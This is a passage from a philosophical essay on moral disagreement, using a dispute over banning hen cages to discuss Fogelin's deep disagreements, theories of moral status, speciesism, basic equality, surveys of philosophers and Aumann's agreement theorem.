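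That does not make moral claims matters of opinion. As Pigden points out, Russell proves in much the same way that claims about the past do not entail substantial claims about the future, and nobody infers that claims about the future are neither true nor false. The way cages affect hens may even necessarily make the cages wrong. But the statement linking those effects to the wrongness would still not be a truth of logic, so Paul could deny it without contradicting himself.

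Facts might still support a moral claim without entailing it, but only for someone who already believes that those facts bear on the claim. In the example of the test kit with the doubtful labels, a result changes a person's credence only through what she already believes about how results and parasites are connected. Likewise, a report of broken bones can make Paul think it more probable that cages are wrong only if he already sees some connection between injuries to hens and wrongdoing.

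### When there is nothing to argue from

Nora needs a moral premise that Paul accepts, and if he rejects hers, she will try to argue for it. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 1985) claims that in some disputes she could not argue for it at all.

He begins with two people running errands. One wants to buy the fish last. The other wants to go to the supermarket last so the ice cream won't melt. The first objects that the traffic that way is horrible at this time of day, and the second replies that it is Saturday. Each remark counts as a reason because they both know the town and prefer fresh fish to rotten fish, though neither needs to say so. People who argue also share ways of settling questions. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up, and if one asked why anybody should trust record books, the other would hardly know how to answer.

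Fogelin calls an argument normal when it has a background like this. Even the insults that people use in arguments depend on it. To call Paul pig-headed is to say that he ignores reasons whose force he would recognise if he had less at stake. Part of the background consists of framework propositions, which are claims that people argue from and do not normally argue about. Fogelin took the idea from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared such claims to the hinges on which our questions and doubts turn. His argument then goes like this:

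1. To argue is to offer grounds that the other person can recognise as compelling.
2. People can do this only against a background of shared beliefs, preferences and procedures.
3. Some disagreements come from a clash of framework propositions. Fogelin calls these deep.
4. In a deep disagreement, the people involved lack the background that would make anything one of them offers a compelling ground for the other.
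5. So argument cannot resolve a deep disagreement.

A disagreement can be heated or last for years without being deep, and it can be deep even when both people are unbiased, consistent and careful. Fogelin thought that people in a deep disagreement may keep using words like "proves" and "therefore", but that these words no longer help them resolve it.

His first example is abortion. Each side can point out bias, vagueness and bad logic in the other's arguments, but the dispute continues after both have corrected these faults. The two sides can agree about when the heart starts to beat, when brain waves appear and when a fetus could survive outside the womb, and even that human life is sacred, but still disagree about whether the fetus has moral status. They can't settle that question with biology, or with moral principles that only cover how to treat beings who already have moral status.

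His second example is affirmative action quotas, which reserve places for members of groups that have suffered discrimination. Opponents argue that quotas are unfair to individuals. Some beneficiaries have never suffered from prejudice, while others who have suffered from it get nothing because the quotas don't cover their group. Some of the people who lose out under quotas never gained from discrimination, while many who did gain lose nothing. Opponents add that these mismatches are too large, and too easy to avoid, to excuse as administrative error.

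Supporters of quotas can accept all of this. They reply that members of a ruling white majority mistreated the victims of racial prejudice because they were black. On this view one group owes redress to another, and it matters little that the costs and benefits fall unevenly on individuals. Opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. Fogelin admitted that he could see no way to decide between these assumptions.

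Fogelin argues that each framework proposition belongs to a whole system of beliefs, examples and habits of thought, which he calls, following Wittgenstein, a form of life. This is his reply to the obvious suggestion that the two sides state their framework propositions and discuss them directly. For example, someone who thinks that a fetus is a person may believe that an immortal soul enters the egg at conception, and may believe this as part of a religious tradition that rests on revelation and faith. Wittgenstein imagined meeting people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. He thought that we could give them reasons for trusting physics, but that the reasons would run out and leave only persuasion, as when missionaries convert a population.

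The quota example fits this account less well than Fogelin suggests. He says in a closing note that, in his experience, everyone finds the appeal to individual rights at least somewhat persuasive, while many find little force in the appeal to group rights. If so, supporters of quotas accept their opponents' principle and add another. The two sides then share a premise and disagree partly about how much weight it should have.

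### Four replies

Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, explains that Fogelin's paper can mean two things. Fogelin may mean that some beliefs are beyond rational assessment, so that no good reason for or against them could exist. Or he may mean that good reasons exist for every belief, but that people with very different systems of belief cannot find any that both sides accept.

Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues against the first of these ideas. People who argue about whether groups have moral standing work out what the claim implies, compare it with similar claims and answer objections, and some change their minds. For example, someone who thinks that one country can owe another compensation for a war that ended a century ago already seems to accept that groups can have claims.

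Feldman also thinks Fogelin overlooked one way to resolve a disagreement, which is for both sides to suspend judgment. Suppose you and a friend disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1955, and two equally good encyclopedias give different answers. You should both suspend judgment, and then you no longer disagree, even though you haven't found out who won. Feldman applies the same reasoning to framework propositions. A person's evidence supports the claim that groups have moral standing, counts against it, or is neutral, and if it is neutral she should suspend judgment. If framework propositions were beyond rational assessment, that would be another reason not to believe one's own.

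Feldman's first point seems right, and it refutes the idea that nobody can reason about a framework proposition. His second point is not enough for Nora and Paul, because even if both suspend judgment about whether hens have moral status, the law must still either allow cages or ban them. Feldman accepts that governments have to act while the question is open. People as far apart as Elga's Ann and Beth would also have to suspend judgment about so much that they might have little left to reason with.

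Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that Feldman makes resolution too easy. If Nora stops believing that hens have moral status and Paul stops believing that they lack it, they reach a consensus, but they agree only that hens either have it or do not. They could have done this before exchanging any arguments. Henderson draws on the philosopher Isaac Levi, who distinguished the consensus people retreat to at the start of an inquiry from the consensus they reach by its end. In her view, an argument is productive if it adds to what both people accept, but it resolves their dispute in a substantial sense only when they agree on the claims that matter to the dispute.

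She also defends the second reading of Fogelin, on which the problem is a lack of common ground. Fogelin wrote that argument becomes impossible "to the extent that" its context stops being normal, which suggests that the difficulty comes in degrees. On this reading, the less common ground people have, the harder it is for them to argue productively, until at some point they cannot do it in practice. This claim is more modest and more believable than the one Feldman refuted.

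Phillips (2008) argues in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument* that people can argue productively without sharing any beliefs about the topic. They need enough common language to understand each other. They must also let each other speak, be sincere, be willing to examine any belief the other challenges, and respond rationally to the evidence. They also need the skill to work out where their disagreement lies. Phillips thinks Fogelin went wrong by comparing disagreements about abortion with disagreements about errands, when he should have compared them with serious disagreements that people had resolved. She accepts that arguing is difficult when people's views are far apart. Two doctors with opposed views on medical ethics might need hours to find the source of their disagreement when their patient has minutes. But she considers this a practical obstacle that people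 could overcome with more time or practice.

Phillips argues that even the baseball record book is open to challenge. Boris might tell Doris that he has found many mistakes in other books from the same publisher. This is a good reply to Fogelin, but it works only because Doris agrees that a publisher's past mistakes make its other books less trustworthy. If she did not, Boris would have to find something else she accepts. So Phillips shows that they need not share any particular belief about baseball at the start, but not that Boris could persuade Doris without a premise she accepts.

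Phillips's rule that people must respond rationally to evidence also assumes that they agree on what evidence is. Lavorerio (2019), in *Fogelin's Theory of Deep Disagreements*, gives the example of a friend who says that you should see a doctor because of the position of Mars. If she had said that your mole had changed colour, you would have had a reason to consider. But you do not think the position of Mars is even a weak reason to see a doctor. Yet your friend has been responsible by the standards of astrology. You could both follow Phillips's rule as you each understand it and get no closer to agreement.

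David Hitchcock has a more personal objection. He was in the audience when Fogelin presented the paper in 1983. He then thought abortion was wrong, because he believed that the unborn child becomes a person with a right to life at some point in its development. He was also committed to the human rights recognised in international law and knew the biology. In *Deep disagreement as intellectual colonialism*, Hitchcock (2020) recalls hearing Fogelin attribute his opinion to a belief in souls and suggest that argument with people like him was impossible. He resented being treated as someone to persuade rather than reason with. He now thinks that people who consider themselves enlightened use the idea of deep disagreement to dismiss their opponents, and that philosophers should give up the idea.

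Hitchcock adds that nobody can ever know that a disagreement is deep, because however long people have talked, they cannot be sure they have tried every argument. His example, which builds on one from a health care ethics consultant called Adams, is a husband and his wife's parents who disagree about whether to withdraw the feeding tube that keeps her alive. Hitchcock also quotes the philosopher Andrew Lugg, who replied to Fogelin in 1986 that people often move towards common ground by arguing and don't need to have it at the start. Hitchcock would ask the followers of Wittgenstein's oracle what experiences had led them to trust it and whether anything could make them doubt it. If they disagreed with him about the temperature at which water boils, he would suggest that they measure it with a thermometer, after asking the oracle's permission if necessary.

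Fogelin's description of opponents of abortion was too narrow, and it shows how easily people can decide that a disagreement is deep when they have not listened to the other side. But some disagreements may still be deep even though people misuse the label, and arguments may sometimes run out even though we can never be sure that they have. Hitchcock himself says that some people may reason together long and well without ever agreeing. But he does establish that Nora should not give up on reasoning with Paul just because they seem to be far apart, since the next thing Paul says might contain the premise she needs.

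### What the two sides need in common

People can support the same law without sharing the premises behind it. In Hitchcock's example, a feminist and an evangelical Christian both want the law to prohibit prostitution, but for different reasons. To persuade someone by argument, though, a person needs premises they both accept. The following list begins with what every argument needs and ends with what only arguments about action need.

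1. Shared meanings. Phillips imagines James and Aretha arguing about whether God exists. James uses "God" for a creator of the universe, and Aretha uses it for a spirit that unifies the universe. Both believe in the spirit and neither believes in the creator, but they will go on contradicting each other until one of them asks what the other means.

2. Logic. Suppose Paul accepts that it is wrong to cause needless suffering and that cages cause it, but will not conclude that cages are wrong. Nora asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then cages are wrong. He accepts it and still will not draw the conclusion. She could add premises forever, as Achilles does in Lewis Carroll's story about his argument with a tortoise, because what Paul lacks is not a premise.

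3. Standards of evidence. A scientist tells a parent that autism is no more common among vaccinated children than among others. The parent replies that some children first showed signs of autism shortly after a jab. Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, suggests that for such a parent these cases have become the clearest example of what evidence is. If the statistics disagree with them, she concludes that the statistics have missed something, so better statistics will not change her mind.

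4. A moral principle that links facts to action. Two officials agree that a college gives every applicant the same test, and that few applicants from one part of the city pass it. One thinks that fairness means equal opportunity and sees nothing to correct. The other thinks that it means equal results and sees an injustice. They can collect more figures, but they disagree about what would make any figure a reason to act.

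5. Agreement on who falls under the principle. Nora and Paul might both hold that it is wrong to make a being with moral status suffer for the sake of cheap food. If Paul thinks that hens have no moral status, her reports of broken bones have no bearing, for him, on whether to ban cages. Philosophers have proposed various criteria of moral status, such as being able to feel pain, but Nora and Paul may disagree about those too.

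6. A rule for weighing principles that conflict. Wild dogs wander onto a building site. One builder wants to call her husband, a hunter, to shoot them, and another wants to wait for animal control. Both care about people's safety and about animals. Phillips thinks that evidence could help them, for instance by showing whether anyone is really in danger. But if they agree that the danger is small and not zero, they still have to decide how much risk to people would justify killing the dogs. Even a person arguing with himself can get stuck here. Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student in the Second World War who had to choose between staying with his sick mother and joining the resistance. As Arroyo recounts, Sartre thought that neither Christian nor Kantian morality could tell him which to do.

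Nora and Paul must share some of the first three from the start. They can sort out a disputed word such as "cruel" only by using other words they both understand. They can correct a mistake in reasoning, but someone who never draws conclusions from what he accepts will not draw them from a lesson in logic either. They also need enough common standards of evidence to examine the ones they dispute. The scientist might ask the parent what she would think if a child had first shown signs of autism in the week he got new shoes. If she would call that a coincidence, she already has a standard she can apply to the vaccine. Both sides also need Phillips's habits of sincerity and willingness to listen, because someone who lacks them can ignore an argument for acquiring them.

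They can reach the last three by argument, but they need some other moral judgment to start from. If Paul accepted no moral claim bearing on hens, Nora could offer only facts, and by Russell's theorem these would not entail that he ought to do anything for hens. Nora does not have to share the judgment she argues from, as long as Paul holds it. Suppose he thinks it is wrong to kick a dog because it hurts the dog. She can ask what makes a hen's pain different. If he finds no difference, he has to change his mind about something, though logic does not determine what. He may decide that hens have moral status after all, or that kicking dogs is wrong only because it makes people callous. Nora can then ask whether he would still object if the person kicking the dog could not become any more callous.

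## Rival premises about moral status and equality

If Paul would still object to kicking the dog, he thinks its pain matters for the dog's own sake, so he already grants it moral status. If he would not, his concern is for people, as Kant's was when he condemned cruelty to animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* treats reasons based on concern for people as separate from moral status. Nora's claim is about the hens themselves, and to defend it she has to say what gives a being moral status.

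### What could give a being moral status

Paintings and cars have no moral status. According to *Moral Status*, this is because nothing can go well or badly for them, so they have no interests. Philosophers disagree about what a being needs besides interests to have moral status.

Peter Singer, the philosopher known for *Animal Liberation*, bases moral status on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. In his view, a being that feels nothing has no interests to consider, and equal suffering counts equally, whoever feels it. People who accept this can still think a woman's death is worse than a bird's, because she loses plans and friendships that the bird never had. But a newborn with a disease that will kill her within weeks may stand to lose about as much as a dog, and sentience doesn't explain why most people still think the newborn has the higher status.

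Kant based moral status on rational agency, the capacity to choose one's aims by reasoning. Later philosophers have proposed related capacities, such as being aware of oneself over time. Newborns have none of these capacities. Someone who holds this view can still condemn killing a newborn because of what it would do to her parents, but that reason concerns the parents' interests rather than the newborn's.

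Other philosophers hold that the potential to become a rational agent counts toward moral status. Don Marquis argued in 1989 that killing is wrong because it takes away a future like ours, and an early fetus normally has such a future. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. Defenders reply that we owe children something because of what they may become. For example, we would wrong a child if nobody prepared her to vote as an adult, but we do not wrong a dog by leaving it unprepared. Another objection is that losing a future matters only to a being with enough psychological connection to that future, which an early fetus seems to lack.

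If being human gives someone moral status, every human being has it, whatever their abilities. But being human cannot be the only basis for moral status, because an intelligent Martian would seem to deserve as much as we do. It would also be odd to rank a human above a Martian if both had profound cognitive disabilities and the same abilities. Some philosophers therefore grant moral status to members of any species whose typical members can reason. Jeff McMahan objects that, on this view, if scientists made some chimpanzees far cleverer and these came to outnumber the rest, the ordinary chimpanzees would gain moral status although nothing about them had changed.

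Finally, some philosophers base moral status on relationships. Eva Feder Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. Parents have special reasons to protect their children, but moral status is supposed to give everyone a reason, including strangers. If a baby's status came only from its ties to other humans, a visiting Martian would have no reason not to kill it.

### The same facts, different verdicts

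Suppose everyone agrees on the facts in five cases. A five-day-old embryo feels nothing. A healthy newborn feels pain but can't yet reason. An adult with a profound cognitive disability is conscious and enjoys company, but has never been able to reason about what to do and never will be. A pig feels pain and fear but cannot reflect on its aims. A couple plan to conceive a child next year. The table shows whether each being would have moral status now if the criterion on the left were the only one.

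| Criterion | Embryo | Newborn | Adult with profound cognitive disability | Pig | Person not yet conceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rational agency | no | no | no | no | no |
| Potential for rational agency | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Human species | yes, if it is already a human being | yes | yes | no | no |
| Relationships | depends on whether anyone already counts as its parent | yes | yes | no, unless it belongs to a human community | no |

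More biological knowledge would not make the first four columns uniform. Even the question of whether an embryo is already a human being is partly about how to use the words "human being". Jonathan Glover remarked that a man promised a chicken dinner would have grounds for complaint if he were served an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

The criteria give the same result only for the person not yet conceived, who has no moral status yet because nobody exists who could feel, reason or have parents. But she will have moral status later if the couple conceive her, and what people do now can harm her then. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and she cuts her foot on it ten years later, the fact that she did not exist when he left it does not excuse him. It is harder to say whether the couple have any reason to conceive her for her own sake. Some philosophers think a good life is a reason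 to create someone, and others think nobody misses out if she is never conceived.

People outside philosophy also use different criteria. *Clinicians' criteria for fetal moral status* (2024) found that clinicians, whatever their specialty, tended to think that moral status grows during pregnancy and depends partly on viability, the ability to live outside the uterus. They did not think the ability to feel pain matters. Proof that a fetus feels pain from a certain week would therefore settle its status for someone who relies on sentience but would not change these clinicians' views.

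Moral status may also come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes full moral status as involving a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it, even to save several others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help it and to treat it fairly. A being with lower status might have weaker protection, so that we need a good reason to kill a dog but only a slight one to kill a fish. It might also have fewer kinds of protection. Someone who thinks it wrong to hurt a chicken but not to kill it could support Nora's ban and still eat chicken. So even if Paul comes to agree that hens have moral status, he and Nora may still disagree about what people owe them.

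### The argument from overlap

People who give animals little or no moral status often say that animals cannot reason, talk or make moral choices. But some human beings cannot do these things either. The argument that Singer made famous in *Animal Liberation* starts from this overlap between species:

1. Beings that are alike in every respect relevant to moral status have the same moral status.
2. The relevant respects are an individual's own mental capacities. Species is not relevant in itself, just as race and sex are not.
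3. Some human beings have mental capacities no greater than a pig's.
4. So those human beings and pigs have the same moral status.
5. It would be wrong to confine and kill those human beings for food.
6. So it is wrong to confine and kill pigs for food.

The third premise is factual, and a few human beings are enough to make it true. Newborns are the usual example, but someone who counts potential toward moral status can set them aside, so the argument depends mainly on adults with the most profound cognitive disabilities.

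Someone who accepted step 4 but was sure we may eat pigs could give up premise 5 instead, though hardly anyone does. Singer wants people to treat animals much better, but he thinks killing a newborn is less serious than killing a being who is aware of herself as existing over time. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, observes that Singer and opponents of abortion both accept "if abortion, then infanticide". The opponents treat it as an objection to abortion, while Singer treats it as an argument for allowing some infanticide.

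Williams rejects premise 2. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking what each of them can do. Singer calls it speciesism to favour members of our own species merely because they are human. Williams answers that "it's a human being" can be a reason by itself. We don't have to believe that humans matter more to the universe, only that they matter more to us. He also thinks the comparison with racism fails, because racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about other people's intelligence or character, while people who rescue humans first don't rely on such claims. And if premise 2 is that self-awareness matters and being human does not, Williams asks why, since human beings are the ones who value self-awareness.

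*A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against Julian Savulescu's objections that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. The first objection has some force. A racist could give up his false claims and say only that his own race matters more to him, and few people would accept that as a justification. Williams allows that people can criticise loyalties, including loyalty to humans, and that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies towards animals. His argument makes it reasonable to rescue a child before a pig, but it does not show that the pig lacks moral status. Being loyal to one group doesn't imply that everyone else counts for nothing, so accepting Williams's argument would not give Paul a defence of cages.

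Shelly Kagan objects that Singer has not shown speciesism to be a prejudice. Singer relies on the judgment that similar interests count equally whatever the species, and a speciesist can rely just as sincerely on the judgment that human interests count for more. Kagan adds that Singer does not treat all interests equally himself. Plants have an interest in water, but Singer gives it no weight because plants feel nothing. If he may draw a line at sentience because it seems right to him, a speciesist may draw one at humanity. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer replies that Kagan has misunderstood both the argument and the principle of equal consideration. He holds that plants have no interests, so ignoring them is not unequal consideration. This answers the plant example, but not Kagan's point that both sides rely on a basic moral judgment. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*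 says that many philosophers find Kagan's argument deeply unsatisfactory, but defends his conclusion with a different argument.

Kagan also thinks that most people are not really speciesists. They care about persons, meaning beings who are rational and self-aware, and about beings who could have been persons. He calls this view modal personism. An adult with a profound disability could have been a person if not for an injury or illness, whereas a pig never could. Kagan is not confident that the view can be defended. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, argues that it protects fewer people than it seems to, because on one plausible account of what makes someone the same individual over time, many of the people it is supposed to cover could never have been persons. He also argues that extending the view to beings who may still become persons would have implausible implications for abortion and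 some animals.

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum dispute premise 3 instead. They argue that a baby who plays "I smile, then you smile" with her father is already following a rule, though incompletely, as long as he is trying to help her learn to reason. Similarly, a beginner who slowly presses the right piano keys is already playing the piano. Many adults with profound disabilities can do the same with their carers, who can reasonably treat reasoning as part of a flourishing human life even if the person will never achieve it. A dog can flourish without reasoning, so playing the same game with its owner doesn't give it even an incomplete capacity to follow rules. This gives the baby and the dog different status without appealing directly to species. But for the disabled adult, the difference still depends on what counts as flourishing for a human being, and someone who accepts premise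 2 will ask why that should matter. Jaworska and Tannenbaum also leave open whether the higher status they defend is full moral status.

### Three meanings of equality

Nora and Paul agree that all people are equal, but this can mean several things. It can be a description, meaning that people are the same in some respect, such as strength or intelligence, which is nearly always false. It can be a claim about worth, meaning that nobody has a higher moral status than anyone else, which philosophers call basic equality. It can also be a rule about how people or governments should act, for example that every adult should get one vote. A monarchist could believe that a king and a ploughman have equal worth and still deny the ploughman a vote.

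Singer writes that equality is "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact" (quoted in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*). He does not want the case against racism to depend on what psychologists discover about intelligence. But he still needs a fact to determine who the ideal covers, and he uses sentience. In *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*, Carter (2022) holds that to call people basically equal is to say that they are alike in some relevant descriptive sense and that this is why we should treat them as equals.

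Nearly everyone accepts the principle, which goes back to Aristotle, that we should treat like cases alike. It settles very little, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. Opponents of votes for women could accept it and still claim that women differed from men in ways that mattered to voting. Hens feel pain, as people do, but cannot reason. The principle requires Paul to be consistent, but it does not specify which similarities count. The first premise of the overlap argument is a version of this principle, which is why philosophers argue mostly about the second.

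### What makes people equal in worth

People differ in intelligence, foresight, self-control, sympathy and every other capacity that philosophers have proposed as the basis of equality. If the capacity to reason gives people moral status, it seems that better reasoners should have more of it, yet few people would accept that a cleverer person has a stronger right to life. Richard Arneson pressed this problem in 1999 by comparing an ordinary adult, who can choose among many aims, with a being who in its whole life could "set just a few ends and make just a few choices". If choosing aims is what matters, it is hard to see why the two should have exactly the same status.

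In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls answered with the idea of a range property. Being inside a circle is one such property, because some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. Rawls thought that people are owed equal justice if they have at least a minimum capacity to form a view of their own good and to have a sense of justice, and that differences above the minimum do not count. The idea shows how people can be equal in one respect while differing in the capacities behind it, but it doesn't explain why reaching the minimum should matter more than how far someone exceeds it.

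A defender of basic equality needs a reason to ignore differences between people, and Jeremy Waldron tries to supply one. The law has good reason to ignore a similar difference between towns. Princeton is well inside New Jersey and Hoboken is on its edge, but both are equally in New Jersey, and that is what matters legally. In *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002), Waldron finds a reason for ignoring differences between people in John Locke's religious thought. Anyone who can reason well enough to grasp that God exists has a duty to serve God, and differences in cleverness are unimportant compared with that relationship. This argument gives an atheist no reason to ignore those differences. In *One Another's Equals* (2017), Waldron relies more on a group of capacities, including reason, moral choice and love, and on how people use them over a whole life. Whole lives are hard to rank in this way,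 but people still have each of these capacities to different degrees.

Ian Carter bases equality on respect. Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, argues that to respect people is to treat them as "opaque", attending only to their outward features as agents. If an adult has the basic abilities of an agent, an official would insult her by measuring how wise she was before letting her marry or vote. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, adds that we can have a moral reason to ignore differences without denying that they exist. Christopher Nathan objected that the view might forbid ordinary judgments about other people's abilities, such as an employer's opinion of a job applicant. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, considers a version in which individuals need to avoid judging only each other's most basic abilities as agents, while the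 state must also avoid judging some other abilities.

Carter gives a good account of why we should not grade our fellow citizens. But somebody has to assess people's capacities to decide whether they have reached the minimum. Newborns and some disabled adults have not reached it, so his view needs something else to protect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes proposals to grant full status "by courtesy" or "by proxy". People who think that such human beings have full status in their own right are likely to find these proposals inadequate. One can also ask why we owe everyone above the minimum the same respect, unless we already believe that they are equals.

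Arneson later called basic equality "neither acceptable nor rejectable". He could not find a convincing basis for it but was not prepared to give it up. Similarly, most people are much surer that human beings are equal than they are of any theory about why. Basic equality therefore works as a framework proposition for them, and Nora and Paul can argue from it about many things. It helps them less with hens, because they have no agreed account of what makes people equal and so cannot check whether hens meet the same standard.

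### Equal consideration, equal treatment and equal outcomes

Singer uses a medical case to explain what equal status requires. A rescuer with two doses of morphine finds one person in agony with a crushed leg and another in slight pain from a gashed thigh. Equal treatment would mean giving each person one dose. Equal consideration, which means giving the same weight to similar interests, may mean giving both doses to the person with the crushed leg, if the second dose would relieve more of that person's pain than of the other's.

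In the other case, the first person has already lost a leg and is about to lose a toe, while the second is about to lose a leg. The rescuer can treat only one of them. Equal consideration favours saving the leg, because a leg matters more than a toe. But saving the toe would bring the two closer to an equal outcome, since each would then have lost a leg. So even someone who believes in equal status need not aim at equal outcomes. Harry Frankfurt argues in *Equality and Respect* that a bad life is bad in itself, not because other people have better ones.

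Equal moral status may also be compatible with favouring some people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a father has two reasons not to kill his child: the child's moral status, which gives everyone a reason, and his being the child's father, which doesn't imply that other children matter less. If fellow citizens have a similar relationship, a government can do more for its own citizens without giving foreigners a lower moral status.

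Philosophers disagree about whether people have special duties to their fellow citizens. David Miller thinks that nations, like families and friendships, are valuable relationships that bring special obligations. Michael Blake argues that a state forces its own citizens to obey its laws and pay its taxes, so it owes them a justification that it does not owe to outsiders. Robert Goodin thinks special duties to compatriots are mostly a way of dividing up duties that we have to everyone, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor. People whose own state cannot protect them therefore become the responsibility of the rest of us. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that it makes no moral difference whether the person I can help is a neighbour's child or a stranger in Bengal.

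All four can accept that foreigners and compatriots have equal moral status. They disagree about whether nationality is a reason to give some people extra help, much as Williams and Singer disagree about species. But equal status limits what may be done to provide that help. A father may feed his own child first, but he may not kill another child to do it, and a government may not test dangerous drugs on foreigners to save its own citizens.

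### How philosophers divide

In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Of these, 81.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that abortion in the first three months is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 13.1 per cent that it is impermissible. They were more divided about eating animals and animal products. In ordinary circumstances, 48.0 per cent thought it permissible to eat meat, 26.5 per cent animal products such as eggs but not meat, and 18.4 per cent neither. Specialists in ethics were divided in much the same way, with about 49 per cent favouring vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 45 per cent of all respondents.

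These answers do not reveal what people think about moral status. For example, Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that abortion can be permissible even if the fetus has a right to life, because a woman need not let someone else use her body. A philosopher could also give up meat to protect the climate. PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, which lists all 100 questions, has none on moral status, and the nearest were about consciousness and the environment. Of those who answered, 88.6 per cent thought that some cats are conscious, 84.3 per cent that some newborn babies are, 65.3 per cent that some fish are and 34.5 per cent that some flies are. On environmental ethics, 50.7 per cent favoured a view that is not centred on human beings, and 42.2 per cent favoured one that is. Since almost nine in ten thought cats conscious and nearly half thought it permissible to eat meat, many philosophers must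 believe both that some animals are conscious and that we may eat animals, so the dispute about meat can't be only about whether animals have minds.

Two newer surveys covered bioethicists, who study the ethics of medicine and the life sciences. Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed 824 in the United States, a response rate of 48 per cent according to *Survey*, a forum post about the results. Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, compared these answers with those of 200 scholars they had surveyed themselves. In the first survey, 87 per cent said abortion was permissible, compared with 77.5 per cent in the second. In the second, 60.5 per cent of theists but only 10 per cent of atheists denied that it was permissible.

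Pierson and colleagues also asked how many chimpanzee deaths, up to 1,000, it would be acceptable to cause to prevent one human death. The median answer was 14, which gives chimpanzees some weight but much less than humans, either because respondents gave them a lower moral status or because they thought a chimpanzee loses less by dying. In the smaller survey, only 13.5 per cent thought it wrong to use any animals in medical research, but 52 per cent rejected the use of great apes.

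Bourget and Chalmers also asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Seven in ten philosophers said yes, and about two in ten said no. For 30 questions, which did not include abortion or eating animals, they compared the answers that the same philosophers gave in 2009 and 2020. Most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points, though individuals who changed their minds in opposite directions may have cancelled each other out.

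## Whether reflection would bring moral premises together

Philosophers' positions hardly changed between 2009 and 2020, but eleven years may be too short a test, and nobody surveyed knew every relevant fact. Suppose Nora and Paul could think about hens for as long as they liked, with all the facts and without making mistakes. Whether they would come to share a moral premise depends partly on what moral claims are.

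### Moral claims in Aumann's framework

The agreement theorem applies only if people agree on what would be true in each possible world. Conflicting moral premises can prevent this agreement, even if moral questions have objectively correct answers, as Cowen and Hanson require.

Suppose Nora and Paul both have a credence of 0.8 that hens are healthier in barns, and they are considering the claim that the law ought to ban cages. Nora thinks the law should ban cages if barns are healthier, so she counts the claim as true in the worlds where they are, and her credence in it is 0.8. Paul thinks the health of hens is no reason for a law, so he counts the claim as true in no world, and his credence in it is 0. They can share a prior about hens, have common knowledge of each other's opinions, and still disagree. The last step of Aumann's proof fails here because Nora and Paul attach the same sentence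 to different sets of worlds.

Moral realists can repair this, because they think there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or does. They can treat the moral status of hens as one more unknown, like the farm the inspector picked. Each world now settles two questions: whether barns are healthier, and whether hens have moral status. Suppose Nora and Paul agree that the law ought to ban cages if both answers are yes, and not otherwise. If she has a credence of 0.9 that hens have moral status and he has one of 0.1, and neither sees a connection between the two questions, their credences that the law ought to ban cages are 0.72 and 0.08. They now disagree only about which world they live in, and the theorem rules that out if they have a common prior and common knowledge of their opinions.

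One might object that basic moral truths hold in every possible world. If hens have moral status, a world in which exactly the same hens lack it may be as impossible as one in which 7 is not prime. Cowen and Hanson point to versions of Bayesian theory that include "impossible possible states", in which people can be unsure of things that logic settles. Nora can then have a credence that hens have moral status, just as a mathematician can have one that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

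The harder problem is finding evidence. Suppose Nora and Paul both start with a probability of 0.5 that hens have moral status, and both think that a person's careful moral impression is right 70 per cent of the time. Nora has the impression that hens have moral status, so she moves to 0.7, while Paul has the opposite impression and moves to 0.3. When they tell each other, the impressions cancel out and both people return to 0.5. But if Paul grew up on an egg farm, Nora may think he would have had the same impression whatever the truth was. His impression then gives her no information, so she stays at 0.7. The test kit with the doubtful labels raised the same difficulty, but Nora and Paul could check the kit on a flock they already knew to be infected. They cannot check moral impressions this way, because they do not know any being's moral status without relying on somebody's moral impressions.

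The repair is not available on every view of morality. If moral disputes are what Stevenson called disagreements in attitude, there may be no further fact to be unsure about. *Moral Disagreement* (Tersman 2021) also describes a simple subjectivism, on which a person who calls something wrong is reporting that she disapproves of it. Nora's report and Paul's could then both be true, and each could accept the other's. The usual objection is that this view implies they have no moral disagreement, when they obviously do.

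### Past agreement as evidence of moral truth

Tersman calls a moral disagreement radical if it would persist in the best circumstances that human inquirers can hope for. Many philosophers think that widespread radical disagreement would count against realism, so realists often argue that there is little of it. They can allow some exceptions. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, says that a lasting disagreement about whether to give 20 or 30 per cent of one's salary to charity would be compatible with realism.

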